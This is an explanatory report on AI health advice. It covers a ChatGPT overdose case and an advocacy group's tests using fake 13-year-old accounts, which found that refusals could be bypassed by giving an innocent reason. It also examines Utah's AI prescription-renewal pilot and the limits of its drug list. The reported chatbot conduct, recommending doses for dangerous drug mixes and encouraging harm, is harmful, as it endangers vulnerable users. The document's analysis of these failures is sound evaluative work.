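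Some of the lawyers' public statements claim more than the published logs show. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the legal group Tech Justice Law, describes the final advice as an "unprompted and lethal dosage recommendation". In the log that SFGATE published, Nelson raised the subject of Xanax himself, although he didn't ask for a specific dose. One of the lawyers also claims that ChatGPT gave no basic warning that the mixture could be fatal, but the log contains a warning that it was dangerous. The complaint, as Engadget quotes it, makes the narrower claim that ChatGPT did not tell Nelson the combination "would likely kill him".

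In a statement to CBS News for *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Engadget reports that the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Retiring the model protects later users from that version, but does not show how its successors would answer the same questions.

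The logs show that ChatGPT recommended a dose for a combination that Smolin thinks nobody should take at any dose, but they do not prove that the recommendation caused Nelson's death. The Xanax in his blood does not show how much he took, or whether he took it before or after reading the answer. He had apparently mixed the same two drugs two weeks earlier and might have done so again without a chatbot. But months of encouragement may have made him more willing to take risks, and his mother believes that ChatGPT gave him a false sense of security.

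### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

An organised test can show more than a single case because the testers choose the questions and can repeat them. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, each with a theme (substance abuse, eating disorders or mental health) and a list of 20 prompts. The Center, a campaign group that describes its work as research, public campaigns and policy advocacy, both chose the questions and judged the answers.

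As a partial check, Associated Press journalists O'Brien and Ortutay reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). They found that ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity and then supplied a detailed, personalized plan for it. A supposed 13-year-old boy gave his weight and asked how to get drunk quickly. ChatGPT answered and soon afterwards wrote an hour-by-hour party plan that mixed alcohol with heavy doses of illegal drugs. The birthdate on the account had no visible effect on these answers. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could easily get the information by giving an innocent reason for wanting it.

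The researchers then repeated their prompts on a larger scale, collecting 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, an average of 20 each. They judged 638 of the responses (53%) harmful, and in 47% of those cases ChatGPT also sent a follow-up message that encouraged further harmful behaviour (Education Week, 2025). This much repetition gives a good idea of how often ChatGPT fails on those prompts, but much less of how it would answer others. The researchers wanted to test the guardrails, so their prompts were probably more provocative than most teenagers' questions. The 53% also covers self-harm and eating disorders, so it is not a failure rate for drug advice alone.

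OpenAI did not directly address these findings. It told the Associated Press that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Center asked the same questions again. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Commission initiative, reports that the share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%. But the original test also found 53%, so the 43% must be an error or come from a different set of responses. The retest therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 was worse, though there is no sign that GPT-5 was better.

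### Safeguards in long conversations

A few weeks after the Center published its report, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a suicidal person to a helpline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through text they should have blocked.

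The company did not explain why safety training degrades. One possible reason is that a model tends to keep complying once it has started, as Wei and colleagues described. This tendency could carry over from one reply to the next, so that each risky answer makes another more likely.

Nelson's logs are weaker evidence of this than they may seem. The version of ChatGPT that refused his question in 2023 was not the one that gave him advice in 2025, and his parents blame the new model for the change. ChatGPT gave the February advice on Xanax and cannabis after only a short exchange and a change of wording. It could also draw on his earlier conversations, so old chats may have influenced new ones. SFGATE found that this stored history was full by the time he died. The conversation of 17 May fits OpenAI's description best, because the advice got worse over 10 hours in a single chat.

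OpenAI has since changed both its models and the software around them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a separate model. ChatGPT uses the notes in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

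In OpenAI's tests, the latest changes increased the rate of safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. The company does not give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes.

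These changes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods in biology and cyber security, but does not mention drug advice. A person who wants to get high without overdosing does not intend to harm anybody, so a system that looks for signs of intent to harm could easily miss the danger. OpenAI may have improved its drug advice in other ways, but the gains it reports for long conversations are not evidence of that.

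### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. If a company claimed that its chatbot could never give a dangerous dose, one authentic log of it doing so would disprove the claim. Mindgard's results show that failures are possible in Doctronic's public chatbot, and Nelson's logs show the same for the version of ChatGPT he used.

Cases like these cannot show how often a failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended safely or how many failures went unnoticed. OpenAI has reported that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If one in a million of them received a dangerous dose recommendation, that would be 40 a day, or about 14,600 a year. At one in 100 million, it would be about 146 a year. A few known cases are compatible with both rates.

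The cases that become public are also an unusual sample. Nelson's chats became public because his mother opened his computer after his death and chose to share what she found. Relatives of other overdose victims may never look at the chat logs. Conversations in which ChatGPT talks somebody out of a dangerous drug combination rarely make the news, so published cases can't show whether it prevents more overdoses than it encourages. Lawsuit counts have similar problems, because they also depend on how willing families and lawyers are to sue. A new suit in July 2026, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, added one more allegation to the total.

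Systematic tests are better for estimating rates. SFGATE reports that OpenAI had scored the version Nelson used at 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones. These scores measure how well the answers met a set of criteria, so a score of 32% does not mean that 68% of answers were dangerous. Still, the low scores suggest that the model's problems with health questions extended well beyond one user.

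Showing what caused a death is even harder, because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot's answer. In Nelson's case it would help to know when he took the Xanax, how much he took and what he had already decided to do, but the logs contain only part of this information.

An absence of reports is weak evidence too. About three months into the renewal pilot, the Utah office wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient who felt dizzy from too high a dose of lisinopril might blame the heat or her age rather than the renewal.

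## Utah's prescription-renewal programme in the official records

Mindgard did not attack the Utah renewal system, and most of what outsiders know about that system comes from documents the state has published. The most important is a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It is still headed "draft", although the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state agreed that for 12 months it would not enforce the licensing rules that would otherwise stop a program from authorising renewals. Patients kept their right to sue, and the office could end the agreement at any time.

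The agreement covers only renewals and gives no special permission to anything else on Doctronic's website, including the public chatbot. It is less clear how separate the chatbot and the renewal program are technically. Doctronic's proposal, which is attached to the agreement, uses the name "health assistant" for both the public chatbot and the program that questions renewal patients. They may share a model, but a shared name is weak evidence of that.

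### From a photograph to a prescription

The proposal sets out the steps of a renewal, and the agreement requires Doctronic to follow them.

| Step | Who or what carries it out | What the agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An outside identity-checking company | Which company |
| Photograph of the label or pill bottle | The AI reads the drug, dose and name, and matches the name to the patient | How accurately it must read labels |
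| Query of Surescripts | A database supplies the latest prescription | Whether ordinary code or the AI compares it with the label |
| Medical questions | The AI asks and the patient answers | When the system needs more than the patient's word |
| Interaction review | The AI reviews the patient's other drugs and supplements | Which interaction data it uses, and how serious an interaction must be to stop a renewal |
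| Decision | The AI applies clinical guidelines | Which guidelines, and how complex a case may be |
| Escalation | The AI, the patient or a pharmacist starts it, and a physician decides | Whether code can force an escalation that the AI fails to start |
| Transmission | Software sends the prescription to the pharmacy, in the first phase only after a physician's review | What stops an order for a drug that is not on the list |

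Surescripts is a US network that holds patients' prescription histories. Suppose the patient in the earlier example photographs an old bottle of 20 mg lisinopril, but her doctor raised the dose to 40 mg last month. Surescripts should show the newer prescription, and the mismatch should send her case to a physician. If her doctor instead told her to stop taking the drug, the old prescription may still look active. The AI is supposed to ask about recent changes in her health, but it could catch this only if she mentions it.

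The medical questions also cover why she takes the drug, whether it works, side effects, allergies, symptoms and any laboratory tests she should have had. If the AI approves the renewal, she gets a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. She must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, but the agreement doesn't give the number.

In the agreement, Doctronic commits to renewing only drugs on the allowed-drug list, but the text does not describe a program that enforces this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each tool is built so that it cannot continue once a case meets a condition for escalation. This may well be true, since deterministic checks are the obvious way to stop a tool, but the published documents do not show which of Doctronic's rules are in code and which depend on the model's judgement. The office now expects any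 company that wants to issue new prescriptions to demonstrate "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", but Doctronic's agreement does not include this requirement.

Doctronic also promised to have a language model review every conversation for errors. A second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but similar tricks can work on both.

Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber when it renews a prescription. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that telling the doctor is up to the patient, but that the company sends its refill data to Surescripts. A doctor whose record system connects to Surescripts can therefore find the renewal. However, if the system renewed the wrong dose, that renewal might become the latest entry in the database, and the dose would then seem correct at the next query.

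### Three phases of review

In phase one, licensed physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If ten renewals in a month contained a serious error, a random 5% sample would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and a 10% sample about 65% of the time.

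The proposal lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. The office has since explained that a company moves to phase two only when it meets its benchmarks and the office approves.

The office has also changed the rule for leaving phase one. Its FAQ gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total. Now each medication group advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The FAQ does not date the change, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* already described the threshold as 250 per medication class in January 2026, so the parties may have worked that way before they changed the contract. The unit has also changed from patients, which the signed text uses, to prescriptions, so a patient who renews three drugs now counts three times.

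The signed list sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and eye drugs. If the medication groups are the same as these classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the system can send out drugs in every group without prior review. Groups of common drugs will reach that stage sooner, so the system could be sending out blood-pressure drugs without prior review while a physician still checks every order for eye drops.

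### How much 250 cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 of the AI's renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^250. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%*.

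The rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, also gives 1.2% (3/250). The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. After 1,250 clean cases, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

The same calculation shows that the new threshold is an improvement. Under the old rule, 250 cases spread evenly over nine groups would have given each group about 28. No errors in 28 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, so an entire class of drugs could have advanced with almost no evidence about it. With 250 cases in every group and no errors, the limit is 1.2% for each.

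These limits are optimistic because they assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 2.4%. The cases also aren't fully independent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A mistake about one patient's kidneys could affect all three renewals, so 250 prescriptions provide less information than prescriptions for 250 different patients would. Doctronic may also change the software before all 250 cases are reviewed, and some of them would then describe an older version.

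A clean record would be even weaker evidence that the system resists deliberate deception. Most patients who want a renewal will photograph a real label and answer honestly. If none of the 250 tried to cheat, a system that accepted every forged label would have the same perfect score as one that rejected them all. Becker's Hospital Review reports a concern that patients with substance use disorders might manipulate automated systems to get drugs. The programme excludes controlled drugs, which removes much of the motive, but only a red team attacking the renewal system itself can measure how well it resists deception.

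### The first five months

Doctronic must send the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, how often physicians agreed with the AI, complaints, and any harm it learns of. After two reports, the office wrote that Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

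In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

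- The AI recommended about 720 renewals, and the first physician agreed with 655 of them.
- A second physician approved about 43 of the remaining 65, so neither physician approved about 22.
- The AI escalated about 280 requests. Physicians considered 193 of these escalations appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

The 97% figure is flattering because the second review could turn disagreements into agreements but did not re-examine renewals the first physician had approved, so it could only raise the figure. The 91% is the better measure, but it measures only whether physicians found a renewal appropriate given the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug, the physician reading its summary might not have known about the drug either and might have wrongly agreed with the AI.

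The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small, without giving its size. The state has started an independent review. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, officials claim that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be meaningful, but testing it requires two physicians to judge the same random sample of cases independently, and second opinions on disputed cases alone are not enough.

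The state and the company reacted differently to the overly cautious escalations. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the office welcomed caution in a new system and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a wait, but it would also change the system that physicians had just reviewed.

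### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

The agreement's proposal promised to share results with the Utah Medical Board, but the board learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed the letter calling for a clinical reassessment at every refill. They warned that patients who keep refilling without a reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and they asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

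The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division wrote that the programme already met the standard of care because physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and added safeguards. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals, but objected that its members should have acted in a public meeting.

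The state's answer is a good reason not to stop phase one, in which a physician checks each renewal. Those patients are in much the same position as patients at an ordinary clinic that uses software to prepare refill requests. But the board's objection applies mostly to the later phases, in which no physician checks a renewal before the patient gets the drug. The pharmacist will know that a renewal comes from an AI and can send it to a physician, but the safety of phase one doesn't show that this is enough. Each renewal will still carry a physician's name, but in the later phases that won't mean a physician has looked at it. The office explains in its FAQ that a physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI.

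Other groups have taken the board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, raised a different concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient.

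The board and the office have since set up a joint working group, and the office now takes new clinical proposals to it before approval.

### Renewals without a full medical record

Surescripts can show which drugs a patient received, but usually not how the patient is doing on them. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI office considered the still-disputed question of whether Doctronic should also have to see a patient's electronic health record. That record can contain blood-pressure readings, kidney and liver tests, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a note that a doctor has stopped a drug.

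The office compared three options:

- Under option A, Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- Under option B, Doctronic would recommend both on the first or second visit, and would record the reason if the patient declined.
- Option C would leave the rules as they were.

It recommended option B, mainly because clinicians also often renew prescriptions with limited records. A clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Telehealth doctors regularly renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Utah also lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Option A would have held Doctronic to a higher standard than these clinicians and pharmacists. It would also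 have excluded some of the people the programme is meant to help, since, by an estimate the office cites, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

The state's other main argument concerns missed medication. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. If a patient with high blood pressure runs out of lisinopril and can't get an appointment for six weeks, a renewal based on incomplete records may well be safer for her than no drug. But the estimate covers every reason for missing medication. Pavelle puts the share caused by difficulty in getting a prescription at about 30%, including people who can't afford the drug. Nobody has yet shown how many deaths an automated renewal service would prevent.

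The office acknowledges the weakness of its comparisons. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, while Doctronic's system has only the conversation and the prescription history. The office also accepts that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which the programme targets.

The memorandum's argument that option A would add little safety is weaker. It says the allowed-drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it later proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing three drugs on the list that reduce clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel). It also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. If those tests are necessary, the list includes drugs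 that need monitoring.

Under the other proposed conditions, patients on the three anticlotting drugs would answer set questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also see a physician after about 90 days, then twice a year. The system would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids on its own. The office also proposed removing a clause from Doctronic's terms of service in which the company claims it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

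The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about this type of drug. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative that was on the list as part of a headache remedy. The signed list had 192 entries, so 190 should remain. The office's FAQ lists these removals and the new phase-two threshold as changes to the contract, but not option B or the conditions for individual drugs. The slides for the board mention better access to health records and a clearer process for certain drugs, but they don't show whether Doctronic must meet all the conditions in the memorandum.

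### Two later agreements

Utah's agreement with Legion Health is narrower and more exact than its agreement with Doctronic. It covers only psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce gives pass marks, which the Doctronic agreement lacks. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000. A patient with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy is referred to a clinician immediately.

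Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's first test. The comparison is rough because the companies may count disagreements differently, and when Doctronic's physicians disagreed, they usually wanted more information rather than calling the renewal wrong. Doctronic's drug list is also much broader, which makes agreement harder.

August AI's programme, which the state announced on 5 October 2026, is closer to Doctronic's. It renews drugs for long-term conditions, checks each request against Surescripts and cannot change a dose. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that it has about 148 drugs on its list and will start with the lower-risk ones. The state has also added clearer liability terms, better links to health records and outside evaluation; critics had faulted Doctronic's programme on all three. Holland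 & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that the programme is limited to stable adults and that prescribers will at first review refills in advance.

### After Doctronic's first year

The 12-month term of Doctronic's agreement ended in late October 2026. The signed agreement let the company request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the term ended, and required the office to decide before the term ended. The office's FAQ now allows two extensions. On 24 October, the FAQ still gave the term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said the office would decide on any continuation, but did not announce one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, mentions that the state kept the programme after the board's protest, but does not mention an extension.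 It is therefore unclear whether Doctronic's system may still renew prescriptions. If the agreement has lapsed, the ordinary licensing rules apply to the company again.

There is no sign that the programme has moved to phase two either. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. The FAQ lists new conditions for phase two but no medication group that has met them.

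The federal government has so far left oversight of the programme to Utah. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declined to comment in January. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's agreements set aside only state rules, so the FDA could still intervene.

Two more reports are due in November. If the agreement has ended, Doctronic has 30 days to give the office a written account of how patients used the system, including any harm, complaints and legal action. The office must report its findings to a legislative committee before 30 November, and that report is public. If it includes how many renewals physicians reviewed in each medication group, and how many of those contained a serious error, anyone can repeat the calculation above with real figures.

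## What a list of allowed drugs leaves unchecked

The allowed-drug list in Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is a table that gives each drug's generic name, one or two diseases it treats, and a class such as "Cardiovascular". The table has no columns for dose, form, length of treatment or other drugs. Of the 192 original entries, only the lidocaine patch names a form.

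The list therefore settles whether the system may handle a drug at all. A safe renewal also depends on the dose (*q*), the form (*f*), the duration (*t*), the patient's other drugs (*O*) and her condition now (*x*). We can write the two tests as

*L(d)* and *S(d, q, f, t, O, x)*,

where *d* is the drug, *L* is the list check and *S* is the test for a safe renewal. *L* takes only the drug's name, which is why the doubled dose of lisinopril passed it in the first example. For the list alone to guarantee safety, every drug on it would have to be safe at every dose, in every form, for every patient. No drug is, because enough of anything is harmful. Shortening the list can reduce the danger, but only an empty list would give a guarantee.

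The examples below use invented patients to show what the list cannot guarantee. They do not show that Doctronic's other checks, such as its separate review of drug interactions, missed any of these problems.

### What the list does well

A list of allowed drugs can prevent whole classes of harm. Utah's list excludes controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers such as OxyContin. If ordinary code checks every order against the list before it is sent, nobody can get OxyContin from the renewal system at any dose, even if the model treats false guidance as official.

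The list also blocks new drugs by default. The system cannot renew one until somebody adds it, whereas a list of forbidden drugs would have to name every dangerous product in advance. The list is also easy to test, because an operator can submit a test order for every drug sold in the United States and confirm that only the listed ones pass.

The code has to compare whole products with the list. Acetaminophen, a common painkiller, is on the list, but some opioid tablets combine it with hydrocodone or oxycodone. A program that accepted any order containing a listed name would approve those tablets.

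The code must also use the right version of the list. In June 2026, Doctronic's public list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, had 190 drugs, as did the state's list after its two removals, but the drugs differed. Doctronic's list still included flecainide, which the state had removed, and lacked the lidocaine patch, which was on the state's list. The company may have been slow to update the web page, which doesn't show which version its renewal system was using.

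### Form and duration

Ketorolac is an anti-inflammatory painkiller from the same family as ibuprofen. The original list gives its uses as "Inflammation" and "Pain". The manufacturer's label, Camber's *Ketorolac Tromethamine Tablets, USP* (2023), allows adults to take the tablets only to continue treatment that began with injections, and limits treatment with both combined to five days. It also rules out use for chronic pain. A ketorolac label reproduced on NDCList, a website that carries copies of US drug labels, warns that the drug can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach and intestines, which can be fatal. It says that anyone who has had a peptic ulcer must not take the drug.

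The label for ketorolac tablets limits treatment to five days. Doctronic's shortest renewal is 30 days, so any ketorolac renewal that the programme allows would exceed the label's limit.

Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, for eye allergies and for inflammation after cataract surgery, and the five-day limit on the tablets does not apply to the drops. The state probably meant the tablets, though. The original list has a separate class for eye drugs, and ketorolac isn't in it. Doctronic's public list puts ketorolac under pain and gives the brand name Toradol, which manufacturers used for the tablets and injections.

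The agreement's limit on renewals could prevent the error, because it follows the accepted standard of care for each drug, which allows no renewals of ketorolac tablets. If Doctronic has set the limit at zero, the entry does no harm, but it also serves no purpose because the drug can't be renewed.

The hormone medroxyprogesterone raises the same problem. Doctronic's public list gives two brand names for it: Provera, a tablet, and Depo-Provera, an injection. The programme excludes injectable drugs, according to the same page, but the generic name alone doesn't identify which product the patient would get.

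A list that also specified each drug's form and maximum number of days could solve these problems. For example, it could include ketorolac eye drops but not the tablets. Both details are part of the order, so code could check them against the list without any information about the patient. The state has already proposed something similar for steroids, where the same drug name covers both short courses that should end and treatment that continues for years.

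### 17,955 pairs

Extra columns help less with drug interactions, because an interaction depends on what else the patient takes. With 190 drugs on the list, the number of possible pairs is

*190 × 189 / 2 = 17,955*.

A pharmacist who spent one minute on each pair of drugs on the list would need about 300 hours. There are also 1,125,180 possible groups of three. These figures leave out every drug that isn't on the list, including those a patient buys without a prescription.

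Most pairs of allowed drugs are harmless, and some are standard treatment, such as lisinopril with amlodipine, which both lower blood pressure. But the list does not show which pairs are dangerous. A patient taking five drugs has 10 pairs to check, and one taking 10 drugs has 45.

Sildenafil (Viagra) and nitroglycerin are both on the list. Patients must not take them together, because the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose a man who has had nitroglycerin tablets for two years in case of chest pain asks to renew his sildenafil. The request passes the check because sildenafil is on the list. The drug classes don't reveal the conflict either, since sildenafil is under "Men's Health" and nitroglycerin is under "Cardiovascular". He may not think to mention the nitroglycerin, because he rarely takes it.

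Removing nitroglycerin from the list would not make the sildenafil renewal any safer, because the man would still have nitroglycerin tablets at home and his own doctor could still renew them. To prevent the combination through the list alone, the state would have to remove sildenafil, along with tadalafil, a similar drug with the same restriction. If the state removed every drug that interacts dangerously with another drug on the market, very few would be left to renew.

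Two prescriptions can also contain the same ingredient. Lisinopril is on the list both by itself and in a combined tablet with hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. Suppose the patient from the earlier example has switched from 20 mg of lisinopril to a combined tablet with the same amount, but her old prescription still looks active. If she renews both, each order matches its own prescription, but she ends up taking 40 mg of lisinopril a day, a dose nobody chose.

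### When a second drug lowers the maximum dose

A list of forbidden pairs would not be enough either, because some drugs can be taken together only at lower doses. Simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, is an example. Many patients take 40 mg a day. PDR, a drug reference, reserves the 80 mg dose for people who have already taken it for a long time, but has no such restriction on 40 mg. The 2019 FDA label for Zocor, the original brand, limits simvastatin to 10 mg a day with diltiazem or verapamil, and 20 mg with amlodipine, because these combinations increase the risk of muscle damage. NDCList's *Simvastatin Tablet, Film Coated*, a copy of a label for the generic drug, has the same limits. All four drugs are on Utah's list.

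Suppose a patient has taken 40 mg of simvastatin for years, and last month a cardiologist added diltiazem for her blood pressure. She asks the system to renew the simvastatin. The drug is on the list, and 40 mg matches her current prescription, so the renewal passes both simple checks described at the start. But the dose is now four times the US maximum for someone taking diltiazem. If the cardiologist had chosen amlodipine instead, the dose would be twice the maximum for that combination.

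At 10 mg of simvastatin, the same pair would be within the limit, so code that checks for this interaction needs to know both drugs and the dose. It also has to split combined tablets into their ingredients, because amlodipine is listed both alone and in a tablet with benazepril. Some rules require information about the patient. For Chinese patients, the 2019 label advises against combining simvastatin with 1 gram or more a day of niacin, which is also on Utah's list.

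Official limits can also differ between countries. Britain's drug regulator, in *Simvastatin dose limitations with concomitant amlodipine or diltiazem*, set a maximum of 20 mg of simvastatin for patients taking amlodipine or diltiazem. A patient who takes 20 mg with diltiazem is within the British limit but at twice the American one. A system in Utah should use the American limit, but somebody has to check that its data come from the right country. The British regulator also noted that it had no restrictions at the time on combining other statins with amlodipine. Switching to another statin may be best for some patients, but Doctronic's system is not allowed to make that change itself.

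### Drugs outside the list

According to the 2019 label, patients must not take simvastatin with clarithromycin or erythromycin, two common antibiotics. Neither is on Utah's list, and the state counts the exclusion of short-course antibiotics among the list's safety features. That exclusion prevents the system from renewing an antibiotic, but a patient could still get a week of clarithromycin from an urgent-care clinic on Monday and ask Doctronic to renew her simvastatin on Tuesday. A later Zocor label from the FDA (2023) also warns about grapefruit juice, which won't appear in any prescription history.

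Apixaban, which prevents blood clots, has a particularly large number of interactions. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban, warns that several groups of drugs increase the risk of bleeding. At least 21 other drugs on Utah's list belong to those groups:

- nine anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen
- eight antidepressants, such as sertraline and venlafaxine
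- aspirin, clopidogrel and ticagrelor, which make blood platelets less likely to stick together
- rivaroxaban, which works in much the same way as apixaban.

Doctors sometimes prescribe one of these drugs with apixaban on purpose, for example when a patient with a heart condition is also depressed, so code that blocked all 21 pairs would stop some good treatment. The system needs to check whether a doctor has already considered the risk or whether the second drug is new. The state has proposed that Doctronic ask patients on apixaban about newly started drugs before each refill, giving anti-inflammatory painkillers and aspirin as examples. If Doctronic asks only about those, it will miss the antidepressants.

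Physicians' reviews of the first renewals can't cover every pair of drugs. Suppose 250 patients in each of the nine drug classes renew one drug and take four others. The physicians would see 9,000 pairs of a renewed drug and another drug. Many would repeat the same few common pairs, and some would include drugs outside the list, so the reviews would probably cover far fewer than half of the 17,955 pairs of listed drugs. A class could pass its 250 reviews without physicians seeing a single case of its most dangerous interaction.

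### A dose that stops being right

In its April reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce described a strict ban on changes to treatment plans as one of the programme's safeguards. The ban usefully prevents the system from inventing a new dose. But the system can then only repeat the old dose, which is sometimes no longer right, or pass the case to a physician.

Many people take apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. The usual dose in the FDA label is 5 mg twice a day. To decide whether a patient should take the lower dose, a doctor counts how many of three conditions are true:

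*n = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL]*.

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Creatinine is a waste product in the blood, and a high level is a sign that the kidneys are working less well. If *n* is 2 or 3, the recommended dose is 2.5 mg twice a day.

A 79-year-old woman weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0. Only her weight counts toward *n*, so *n* = 1 and she should take 5 mg. On her 80th birthday, *n* becomes 2 and the recommended dose falls to 2.5 mg. If she renews the next day, the photograph of her bottle, the prescription history and the order will all show 5 mg, so every comparison will succeed and she will get twice the recommended dose of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

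The system can also renew a dose that has become too low. A man of 82 who weighs 80 kg has a creatinine level of 1.6 during an illness, and his doctor correctly prescribes 2.5 mg. When his level returns to 1.1, he should go back to 5 mg. If the system keeps renewing 2.5 mg, he has less protection against a stroke than his doctor intended.

A programmer could write this rule in a few lines. The identity check would provide the patient's age, and she could enter her weight. Creatinine is harder to get because it requires a recent blood test.

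The rule also applies only to atrial fibrillation, while Utah's list includes apixaban for both atrial fibrillation and blood clots. The label has different doses for different stages of treatment.

| Reason for taking apixaban | Usual adult dose | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 5 mg twice a day, or 2.5 mg if *n* is at least 2 | Long-term |
| New blood clot | 10 mg twice a day, then 5 mg twice a day | 7 days at the higher dose |
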